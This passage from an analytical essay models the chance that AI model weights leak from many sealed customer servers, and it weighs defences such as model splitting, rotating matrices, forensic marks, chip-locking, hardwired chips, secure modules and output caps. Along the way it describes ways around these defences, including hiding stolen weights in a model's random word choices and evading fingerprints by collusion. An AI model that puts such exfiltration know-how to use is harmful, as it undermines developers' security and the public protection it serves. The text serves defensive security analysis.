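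If the model's value rises from $100 million to $400 million, the developer has to make the defence four times as strong at every site to keep the thief's chance of success at 50%, because a thief can choose the weakest site. If each unit of defence costs the same everywhere, total spending on defence grows in proportion to *n* × *V*, the number of sites times the value of the model. Ten times as many sites and four times the value would require 40 times the spending.

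Income from customers may grow with the number of sites, but not necessarily with what a copy is worth to a foreign government. Some defences are also cheaper than this rule implies. A developer pays once to audit the loader program or improve the enclave's design, and every site benefits, whereas guards, inspections and tamper-resistant cabinets cost money at each site.

### Where the contest falls short

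Nobody has measured *d* for a sealed server, and real defences may not weaken as smoothly as the formula implies. A defence can lose most of its strength without any change at the site, as happened when TEE.fail showed a cheap way to watch server memory.

The formula also assumes that attackers can spend whatever would pay off, whereas those in RAND's categories have limited budgets. Against a defence that costs $25 million to match, a category 3 group with $1 million has about a 4% chance of success, however much the model is worth. A category 4 agency with $10 million has about a 29% chance. In the contest, once a model's value passes a certain point, further increases matter mainly because they attract attackers with larger budgets or lead a state to move the model up its list.

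Some motives don't fit the calculation. The employee who leaked Mistral's model apparently acted out of enthusiasm and stood to gain far less than *V*. A government may value a model for reasons it can't express in dollars. It may also decide against stealing one because it fears retaliation if the victim finds out.

The contest covers only one site. An attacker who spends $25 million on one site has a 50% chance of success, but one who spends $12.5 million on each of two equally strong sites has a one in three chance at each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 56%. Splitting the money helps because the first dollars spent on a site raise the chance of success the most. In the earlier example of an agency with 20 attempts a year, spreading them across sites made no difference because every attempt had the same chance of success.

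These limits make the percentages poor forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because a more valuable model justifies more effort from attackers whenever extra effort improves their odds, even with diminishing returns.

### When the value fades

So far we have treated a model's value, *V*, as fixed, but an AI model's value falls over time. Although nobody can recall a leaked copy, it loses value as other people build better or cheaper models. Thieves who know this have less reason to steal an old model than a new one.

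A changing risk is easier to describe with a hazard, the rate at which a site leaks the model at a given moment. Suppose each site has a hazard of *h* per year when the model is new, and that it falls in proportion to the model's value.

1. After a time *t*, the hazard at each site is *h* × exp(−*t*/*τ*). The characteristic time *τ* is how long the value takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level.
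2. Adding up the hazard over *n* sites and all future time gives *nhτ*.
3. If the sites are independent, the chance that none ever leaks the model is exp(−*nhτ*). The chance that a leak ever happens is therefore 1 − exp(−*nhτ*).

With 100 sites and a starting hazard of 1% a year, this chance is 63% if *τ* is one year, 39% if it is six months and 22% if it is three months. If the hazard stayed at 1% forever, a leak would eventually be certain. Because the hazard fades, most models with a *τ* of six months in this example never leak, even if the servers run indefinitely.

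A more valuable model also stays at risk for longer. In the contest, a thief loses interest once *V* falls to $25 million. With a *τ* of six months, a model that starts at $100 million takes about eight months to fall that far, and one that starts at $400 million takes nearly 17.

Some risks, however, persist as a model ages. A technician can lose a drive or misconfigure a server that holds an old model, and people may guard an old model less carefully. If such mistakes added a constant hazard of 0.1% a year at each of 100 sites, the chance of a leak through a mistake would be 5% in the first six months and 63% if the sites kept the model for ten years.

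Predicting that a model will leak eventually is a weaker claim than predicting that it will leak during its useful life, the period in which a copy still gives its holder something not available more cheaply elsewhere. Mistral's leak mattered little to the company because it already had better models. To argue that a leak will do damage, one has to show that it will happen during the model's useful life, and that depends on how quickly models lose their value.

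### The falling price of the same ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI measured the falling cost of AI performance. Its researchers found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates, using five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 line, the line that later went to Los Alamos, could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

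The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. If a stolen copy lost value at the average rate of 13-fold a year, *τ* would be about 4.7 months, and the chance that at least one of the 100 sites ever leaked the model would be 32%.

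Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that found rates from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Falling prices make a stolen model less valuable only to a thief who could buy access to a hosted model instead. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that leading models are becoming more capable, and also cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A company running a stolen 2025 model might pay more for each answer than a competitor who buys access to a newer one. But a cheap hosted model may not suit criminals who want a model without safeguards, or a government that doesn't want an American company to see its questions. For these thieves, the time until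 an equally good model appears with open weights is a better measure of how long the copy stays useful.

### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Several flagship models were two to six months behind when their weights were released, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from an American developer, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

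Other measures give similar or slightly longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability, and calculates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. The lag is longer for an ability that many thieves would want. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity.

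The table uses each lag as the useful life of a copy. The other assumptions are 100 sites and a hazard that stays at 1% a year until an open-weight model catches up.

| Measure | Lag | Chance of a leak within the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days | 22% |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 31% |
| Best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days | 38% |
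| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 39–44% |

Test scores may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. A stolen copy of a closed model could therefore stay useful after an open-weight model has matched its test scores.

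The way models are deployed can shorten the time that a copy stolen from a site stays useful. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a customer's server normally receives a model only after its public release, when part of the lag may already have passed. Some sites also hold models that were never the strongest. A copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from one of Google's connected servers probably gives a thief little today that open-weight models do not.

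A stolen copy also stays useful for testing attacks on the original for as long as customers use it. If a bank keeps an old version on an air-gapped server for two years, thieves have a reason to want that version the whole time.

### The cost of running a stolen model

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that weights may be worth less to a thief than they seem. Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more computation for each answer (inference). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a scenario in which training is stuck at about the level of GPT-4 while the computation behind each answer grows 100-fold.

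In that scenario, stealing the weights saves a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. The thief still has to pay for the extra computation for every answer. If the model were used on a scale close to that of leading models, this computation would cost much more than the training the thief avoided.

Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference computation by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying training computation by five. More exactly, each factor of ten in inference counts for 0.7 of a factor of ten in training. A 100-fold increase in inference is then worth about a 25-fold increase in training, and the stolen file contains none of that improvement. If running costs cut a copy's value to a thief from $400 million to $100 million, the chance of success in the contest would fall from 75% to 50%.

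Ord also considers a scenario that has the opposite effect. A developer can spend the extra computation during training, by having a model think at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers directly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved this way. It played games against itself while searching many moves ahead, learned to predict the moves the search found, then repeated the process from a stronger start. When developers do this with language models, the results of that computation end up in the weights, and a thief gets them without having to spend the extra computation on each answer.

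Falling costs also weaken the first scenario. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on a hard mathematics test. By that December, a newer one needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

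A thief with an old copy gets only some of these savings. Cheaper chips and more efficient software for running models work as well on stolen weights as on legitimate ones. Shorter reasoning comes from training newer models, so the thief would have to repeat that work, perhaps by using the stolen model to train a smaller one. The cost of running a stolen model therefore falls, but more slowly than the cost of the alternatives.

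Running costs also matter less to a thief who has plenty of chips or only a few questions to ask the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million copies of an agent based on Claude Fable 5 at once. With a thousandth of those chips, a government could run at least 30,000 copies. China has less computing power than the United States, but that would do little to stop it from using one stolen model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the AI capacity of a major Huawei data centre at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, and even 7% would be enormous for an intelligence operation. Stewart also describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

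Ord's argument therefore applies most strongly to a company that wants to sell a stolen model's answers to millions of people, and much less to an agency that wants a few thousand answers about its rivals' computer systems.

### AI on the attacker's side

While a model's value fades, AI may be making it easier to steal. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

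The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject. It also includes frauds that used faked voices or faces. These would not open a sealed server, but they might persuade an employee to unlock a door. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes an attack more relevant to careless hosts. In February 2026, someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack, breaking into devices with weak passwords and no second login check.

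AI is also finding more flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos arrived. That was roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Disclosure usually helps defenders because a fix can follow, but air-gapped sites get the fix late.

There is also evidence against a general surge in successful attacks. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced one. Defenders also use AI to search code for weaknesses and watch networks, as GAO notes. But a poll of the public would not detect an attack on a bank's server room, so it is only weakly reassuring about sealed sites.

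In the contest, cheaper attacks mean a lower *c*. If AI halved an attacker's costs, the chance of taking the $100 million model would rise from 50% to 65% unless the developer doubled the defence. AI can't yet carry out every step of an attack, because someone still has to fit a device to a server's memory by hand. It could save attackers more on software attacks, password theft and deceiving employees.

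The hazard fades more slowly if attacks get easier over time. Suppose a model's value fades with a *τ* of six months, while easier attacks alone would double the hazard every year. The hazard still falls, but the chance that at least one of the 100 sites ever leaks the model rises from 39% to 53%. Easier attacks would cancel the fading completely if they doubled the hazard every 4.2 months. The number of reported incidents has grown much more slowly than that, roughly doubling or tripling each year, but it is a poor measure of how much easier it has become to steal a model from a sealed server.

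### A new model at the same site

Fading lowers the risk to each model as it ages, but most customers want upgrades, and each upgrade restarts the process. Suppose a developer replaces the model at the same 100 sites every six months and deletes the old one. If each new model starts with a hazard of 1% a year per site and a *τ* of six months, the chance that it leaks before it is replaced is about 27%. Over three years the sites hold six models, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks while installed is 85%.

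In practice the risks may not be independent. An undetected intruder with a reliable way into a sealed server can steal each upgrade as it arrives. Each stolen copy becomes outdated, but the intruder can replace it with the next one until the developer fixes the flaw or closes the site.

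## Defences that remove a premise

Better hardware, faster fixes and stricter contracts lower the chance that a site leaks the weights, but a thief still needs only one success. Other defences try to change that. A developer can avoid putting a complete model at any site, mark each copy so that a leak can be traced, tie the weights to particular chips, or slow the flow of data out of the building.

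### Splitting the model

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next, so a developer can cut it between two layers and run the parts on different machines. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a split in which the customer's machine runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate results to a server that runs the rest. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a system in which the provider's GPUs do every calculation that uses the weights. A protected virtual machine handles the customer's text and does only the steps that need no weights, such as choosing the next word.

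An attacker who broke into the customer's site would get a few layers in the first design and none in the second. Keeping part of the model with the developer removes two premises, because the customer's site no longer holds the whole model and the developer can make a stolen part useless.

These designs need a constant connection between customer and developer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers, so a 500-word answer of about 670 tokens takes about 670 round trips. At 50 milliseconds each, the trips alone would add 33 seconds. Talaria needs several exchanges in every layer, so the two sides have to be close together. These designs also send intermediate results out of the customer's building, and many customers buy a sealed server to keep their data inside it.

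A developer could instead divide the model among customers. Suppose 50 sites hold the first half, 50 others hold the second half, and each site has an independent 1% chance of a leak per year. If all 100 sites held complete copies, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63%. With halves, a thief needs one of each, and the chance of both leaking in a year is about 16%. But a thief can keep a first half and wait for a second, so the chance rises to 61% over three years.

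The weakness is that any first half works with any second half. If each half worked only with its own partner, the chance that both halves of any pair leaked in the same year would be about 0.5%.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to stop a thief from combining pieces of a model collected at different times. It is designed for strangers who train and run a model together over the internet and share the income. A participant could otherwise leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different piece each time, until they had the whole model.

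The method relies on the fact that multiplying by a matrix and then by its inverse changes nothing. Suppose piece A ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix *V*, and piece B begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix *U*. At regular intervals:

1. The computer holding A generates a random matrix *T* and its inverse *T*⁻¹, and sends them to the computer holding B.
2. A replaces *V* with *VT*, and B replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*.
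3. Both computers delete *T* and *T*⁻¹.

The model still gives the same answers, because *VT* × *T*⁻¹*U* = *VU*. But if a thief copies A on Monday and B on Friday, B contains the inverses of all the matrices generated in between, and the stolen A lacks the matrices that would cancel them. To join the pieces, the thief would need the product of those matrices, which the participants have deleted. Participants briefly see the latest *T*, so the system makes anyone who rejoins wait until that knowledge is useless.

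In the transformer models that most AI companies use, an attacker would need every piece from within three consecutive steps. If the attacker controls a fraction *p* of the computers, *R* copies of each piece run at once, and the model has *S* pieces, the chance of success over *N* steps is roughly *N*(3*pR*)^*S*, as long as 3*pR* is small. For an attacker with 0.1% of the computers, ten copies of each of ten pieces, and a million steps, the changing matrices reduce the chance of collecting the whole model from near certainty to less than one in a billion.

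The protection depends heavily on the share of computers the attacker controls. At 10%, the exact version of the formula gives the attacker a 65% chance of success in any three consecutive steps. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the security of their method weakens when many participants are dishonest.

The tests used two small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. At full numerical precision, 10,000 rounds of changes had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. At lower precision, rounding errors built up unless the computer kept a more precise copy on disk. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time and 10% to GPU memory use.

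The researchers then joined pieces from different times. The resulting model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same standard. A thief who had gathered every piece would therefore have saved at most 40% of that computing.

These simulations ran on a single machine, and a customer's server would be a harder setting. Long and colleagues describe an attack in which the same text passes through the model at two different times. A thief who recorded the intermediate numbers both times could calculate the missing matrices. The researchers consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent among strangers on a network, but a customer who writes the prompts and controls the machine could repeat a text more easily. Two hosts could also agree to copy their pieces at the same moment.

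*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in a simpler version of the idea, which keeps changing two matrices inside the same layer. The product of the two stays the same, so a thief can use it to put the weights back into a standard form. The researchers also got one layer working again after tens of training steps, although relearning a whole model looked much harder. The thief they considered had both matrices from the same moment, which Long and colleagues' system tries to prevent.

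Splitting also conflicts with disconnected use. A site that answers questions with no outside connection must hold the complete model. A customer could put the two halves in separate buildings and join them with a private cable, but would then control both. If the halves belong to different organisations, each needs the other's server to produce every word. If each server works 99% of the time and they fail independently, both are working at once only about 98% of the time.

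Some designs split the work within one server between an enclave and an ordinary GPU that receives only disguised weights. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* how researchers broke a series of these lightweight disguises. They then break the one meant to fix the others, in tests on models adapted from public ones.

### Marks that trace a leak

With forensic marking, every site still holds a complete model, but each copy is slightly different, so the developer can tell which site a leaked copy came from. The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark.

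Brown and colleagues tested a mark that holds 128 bits, enough to record a time and a particular server. They added error-correcting bits so a damaged mark would still be readable, and stored the result as small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. They also used a batch of text to work out which way further training would push those weights, and chose the changes it would disturb least.

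Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, so a sealed server could add a new one whenever it loaded the model. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, or about 900,000 words. Fewer than 3% of the mark's bits changed, and the error correction recovered the full message.

This is good evidence that a mark can survive at least small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, so their results are only weak evidence that it would survive an attack by a thief who knows it exists.

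The developer needs the leaked weights to read this mark. If a thief sells only access to the model, the developer has to identify the copy from its answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving each host a version that answers certain secret questions in a recognisable way. If every version had its own questions, hosts who pooled their copies could compare the answers and refuse any question on which the copies disagreed.

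The remedy is to assign the secret questions at random, so that the copies overlap. Each question has a 24.3% chance of going into each copy. With 2,048 questions, a copy contains about 500 of them, and any three copies have about 29 in common. Three hosts who compare their copies find no differences on those 29. In tests against groups of three, the method identified a guilty host almost every time when there were more than 2,048 questions in total.

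Hosts could also average the weights of their copies to blur the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies groups that train a model together, found ordinary marks inadequate once members combine their copies. Marks trained to withstand averaging worked much better. A member could still try to remove the mark by other means, or leak an earlier version whose mark is weaker.

Tracing works by making a leak more costly for the host. The host in the earlier example accepted an 8% yearly chance of a leak because it stood to lose only $1 million. If a readable mark raised that loss to $4 million, the host would do best to spend $150,000 a year on security instead of $50,000, which would cut the chance to 2%. A mark also lets a careful host show that a leaked copy came from somewhere else.

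This gives a bank with a contract and a reputation a good reason to take care, but it matters little to a hostile state. A foreign intelligence service doesn't expect to face the developer in court, and if it keeps the copy secret, nobody else will be able to read the mark. If it stole the weights from a bank's server, the mark would identify the bank, not the thief. Reading the mark also doesn't get the weights back, whoever took them.

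### Weights locked to one chip

A developer can also try to make a copied file useless on any other machine. Encryption does this only while the key stays secret, and *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) points out that encrypted weights still require a stored key. The paper covers physical unclonable functions (PUFs), which generate a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips and can regenerate it whenever it is needed. It reviews 37 designs that use hardware already on the market, so a developer might not need special chips.

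*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes a scheme that uses a 256-bit key of this kind to rearrange a small model's weights. On any other chip, the weights stay scrambled and the model does not work properly. The paper also presents an attack on the scheme.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) takes fingerprints from other features of a machine, including its clock and the small rounding errors in its arithmetic. Some of these fingerprints identify only the type of device, so a thief could run the stolen model on another machine of the same type.

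Even a perfect fingerprint protects only the stored file, because the chip has to unscramble the weights to run the model. Someone who reads out the unscrambled weights once can save them in a normal file that works on any suitable computer, which exposes the global secret. Locking a model to a chip helps against a stolen drive or a copied backup, but sealed deployments already encrypt those. It doesn't stop a host who can read the memory of a running server.

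### Weights built into the chip

Engineers can remove the file altogether by building the weights into a chip's circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Taalas HC1 chip has a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently wired in and produces 17,000 tokens per second. Anyone can download that model, so the chip has no secret weights to protect.

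The main attraction of these chips is speed. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) puts the throughput of its own design at more than 5,000 times that of an NVIDIA H100. If such chips succeed commercially, developers may ship models this way regardless of the effect on security.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates that copying the weights from an unprotected GPU would cost about $2,000, while extracting them from the wired chip would cost more than $50,000. The thief would strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li expects this to take three to six months for a chip made with an older manufacturing process. The equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent.

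These figures are estimates, not the results of an attack. Li tested only small networks on a reprogrammable chip, and the larger one did not fit. The $50,000 minimum would pay for just five to ten days of equipment rental, so a real attempt could cost much more. But even buying the equipment outright would cost little compared with the worth of a valuable model. A criminal group with the $1 million budget of RAND's third category could buy the cheaper equipment, and an intelligence agency in the fourth could buy any of it.

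An attacker may also be able to recover the weights more cheaply by measuring the chip's power use, which follows repeating patterns because the weights never change. The equipment would cost about $70,000. Li notes that recovering billions of weights this way would need new techniques, and that countermeasures would increase the chip's size and power use by 10% to 20%.

Li's cost analysis also leaves out what the operator could learn by using the chip. In this design, an ordinary computer sends the chip lists of numbers and gets back the results of its matrix multiplications. An operator who chose the inputs carefully could probably work out some of the first layer's matrices by simple algebra, without a microscope.

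The months it takes to extract the weights offer some protection. If a model's value fades with a *τ* of six months, a thief who needs three to six months gets a copy worth 61% to 37% of its value at the time of the theft. But the developer loses time too, because the chip must be manufactured before any customer can use it.

A thief who extracts the weights can run them on ordinary hardware. Every chip of the same design contains the same weights, so a thief would need only one chip from a shipment, and the developer has no key to cancel. The developer also can't update the model without replacing the chip. Li considers the design suitable for models that change every one or two years, and advises adding further protections for models that cost more than $50 million to train.

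Size is another obstacle. Li's optimistic design for a model with 7 billion weights uses eight chips, so a trillion-weight model would need more than 1,100.

### A purpose-built vault

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. An enclave on an ordinary server relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would do little besides accept prompts and return answers, and it would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions.

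The device would hold the weights in an area of memory that it could write to only once. Prompts and results would use a separate area, and the fixed connections to that area could not carry weights. An independent monitor would check that the chip was performing only permitted operations. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, the device would erase its secrets. Because the device is so simple, engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. Such a proof is probably impractical for a modern GPU.

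Nobody has built a tamper-resistant module that can run an AI model. Companies already sell tamper-resistant modules for encryption keys, but those contain far simpler chips than an AI model needs. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that could withstand the most capable states, and expects the complete module to take several years. It suggests that the module should reduce performance by less than about 10%.

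A module would reduce the risk at each site, but one break would still be enough. In the earlier example of 100 sites, a 3% yearly risk from shared flaws and a 0.2% local risk at each site gave a 20.6% chance of a leak. If the module cut the local risk to 0.01%, the total would fall to about 4%. About three-quarters of the remaining risk would come from shared flaws, and a flaw in the module itself would be present at every site.

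The answers would still have to leave the device, and customers could use them to train an imitation of the model. *AI Security Priorities* suggests returning only the chosen words, hiding the model's reasoning and adding noise to the results, but treats imitation as an unsolved problem.

### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who works over a network has to transfer a very large file out of the site. A server that only writes text needs to send little data, so the developer can cap how much it sends. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user generates ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At a company with 1,000 users, that comes to 30 megabytes a day. Even a thief who used the whole allowance would need more than 180 years to copy out a two-terabyte model.

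The cap protects much less when users receive other kinds of output. If each user also received half an hour of video a day, with some images and speech, the allowance would be large enough for a thief to send out the same model in under two days. Brown and colleagues also found that thieves can compress stolen weights, so a model's size protects it less than these figures suggest.

A careful thief would hide the weights inside normal-looking answers. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a compromised server can use those choices as a code. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a check for this:

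1. A trusted system records each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the random choices.
2. A separate server picks some of the records at random and runs them again with the same model and seed.
3. An honest server should have chosen almost exactly the same words, apart from small differences in how chips round numbers. The check flags answers that differ by more than this.

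A thief who wants to stay undetected can hide data only within those small differences. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the capacity available for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy server would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days, less than half that time, so the stolen copy might be obsolete before it was complete.

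The calculation assumes that the thief has no physical access to the server and cannot use side channels, that the logs are accurate, and that an uncompromised server is available to repeat the work. These conditions could hold at a bank that an outsider has hacked, provided the developer controls the checks. They don't hold when the bank itself is the thief, because someone with physical access to the server's memory can copy the weights to a drive and carry it out. A secure weight module with a cap on its output would protect against both thieves better than either measure alone, but it would have to withstand an owner with months to take it apart.

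| Defence | Premise it targets | Does one successful break still suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps part of the model | Every site holds the same content; no recall | Not at a customer's site, but every answer needs a connection |
| Fixed pieces at different sites | Every site holds the same content | No, but one break per piece does, at any time |
| Changing pieces at different sites | Every site holds the same content | No, unless the thief gets all the pieces at nearly the same time |
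| Forensic marks | More sites raise the odds, by making hosts more careful | Yes |
| Weights locked to one chip | Every site holds the same content | Yes, once someone reads the numbers out |
| Weights built into silicon | Every site holds the same content | Yes, perhaps after months of work |
| Secure weight module | More sites raise the odds, by lowering the risk at each | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Every site must hold for as long as the model matters | Yes, if the thief finishes in time or has physical access |

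## Few sites, many sites or open weights

None of these defences lets a disconnected site run a complete model without risking a leak. A developer therefore has to decide whether each site is worth the risk, and a regulator may have to decide whether to allow it.

### What customers gain

A bank that uses a model through an API has to send its data to the developer. A sealed server lets the bank keep the data in its own building. Governments have the same concern on a larger scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes most countries as choosing between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to an outside provider. It cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. A sealed server lets a customer in any of the other countries run a strong model locally.

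Some customers cannot use an API. Military systems, industrial controls and sensitive government offices often have no outside connection, so they must run a model on site or do without one.

Customers who run a foreign supplier's model on their own sites still depend partly on that supplier. Google's connected servers shut down soon after losing contact with Google, so Google could switch them off, either by choice or on a government's orders. Gomes cites a warning that a remote off-switch could put off even allied countries. An air-gapped server keeps running, but its owner still relies on the supplier for repairs and new versions. Removing the connection gives the customer more freedom but leaves the developer unable to monitor the site. Open weights give the customer the most independence, because the customer needs nobody's permission to keep using them.

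### When another site is worth its risk

Adding a site is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the extra chance of a leak multiplied by the loss a leak would cause. If each site has the same independent yearly leak probability *p*, the *n*th site is worth adding when

*B* > *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *L*

Here *B* is the yearly benefit of the site after its running costs, and *L* is the loss from the first leak.

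Suppose each site brings the developer $5 million a year and a leak would cost it $1 billion. The developer believes *p* is 0.1%. The first site then adds an expected loss of $1 million a year, well below its benefit, and each later site adds slightly less. The developer therefore signs up 100 customers.

Researchers then publish a cheap attack on the servers' memory, and the developer raises its estimate of *p* to 1%. The table shows how this changes the decision.

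| Yearly figure | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the first site | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss from all 100 sites | $95 million | $634 million |
| Benefit of all 100 sites | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss avoided by closing one of the 100 | $0.9 million | $3.7 million |

If the developer had known the higher figure at the start, it would have refused the first customer, because the expected loss of $10 million exceeds the $5 million benefit. It would also have rejected the whole plan, which loses $134 million a year on average.

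### The site-by-site trap

The developer now has 100 sites, a total it would not have chosen. But closing any one of them would give up $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $3.7 million, so keeping each one looks sensible. Adding a 101st would also look profitable, because a leak is already so likely that one more site adds little to the risk.

Closing all 100 sites would save the developer $134 million a year, but if it closed them one at a time, each of the first 31 closures would lose money. On these figures, the developer could also become profitable by expanding. With 200 sites, the benefit would be $1 billion and the expected loss $866 million, although the chance of a leak would be 87%. Expansion is profitable only because the calculation leaves out any leaks after the first.

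If every site pays for the risk it adds, the total cannot be a loss, even when the developer decides one site at a time. The developer in the example went wrong because its estimate changed after it had signed the contracts. The same could happen if separate sales teams each treated the other teams' customers as fixed.

The remedy is to compare whole plans, including one with no sites, whenever the estimate changes. An upgrade is a good time to do this because the new model is not yet at any site, so the developer can still choose to send it to all 100 customers, to the ten most secure or to none.

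A developer might argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models already pose so much. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, as well as from its executives. A company could apply the same rule to the claim that a new site adds little risk because the model will probably leak anyway.

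### The developer's loss and the public's

The $1 billion in the example is the developer's own loss. Suppose a leak would cost everyone, including the developer, $10 billion in total because criminals or hostile governments would use the model.

If the developer counted only its own loss, it would accept a first site with a leak probability of up to 0.5% a year. If it counted everyone's loss, it would accept at most 0.05%, or one leak in 2,000 years. But the public's benefit can also be larger than the developer's, since customers usually gain more than they pay. If each site were worth $15 million a year to everyone combined, the limit would rise to 0.15%, which is still less than a third of what the developer would choose for itself.

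RAND warns that one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could have consequences far beyond its own company, and wants policymakers to be able to question companies about their security plans. *AI Security Priorities* proposes public investment in protections that no single company could justify commercially. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells AI security services and could profit from this advice. But the case for public money doesn't depend on who makes it, because a company has little commercial reason to prevent losses that fall on others.

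The gap between the two losses depends on what the model can do. A leaked image generator may hurt its developer more than anyone else. Astra, which OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September 2026, is at the other extreme. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A stolen copy with its safeguards removed could do great damage to people who had never dealt with OpenAI.

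### Treating a sealed deployment as a delayed release

The five premises suggest that, before sending a dangerous model to any customer, the developer should assume that the public will eventually have it and ask whether that would be acceptable. No organisation appears to have adopted this cautious rule for sealed deployments, so it is an inference from the argument.

The rule's main strength is that it needs no estimate of *p*, which nobody has measured. A developer could sell the model freely if it would be content to publish it in a year, and otherwise could keep it at its own sites.

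One part of the rule has a precedent in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required testers to assume that someone might steal the weights. They had to test models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and allow for the further training a realistic attacker could do. These tests measure what a thief would have, but Anthropic did not conclude that every deployment would end in a leak.

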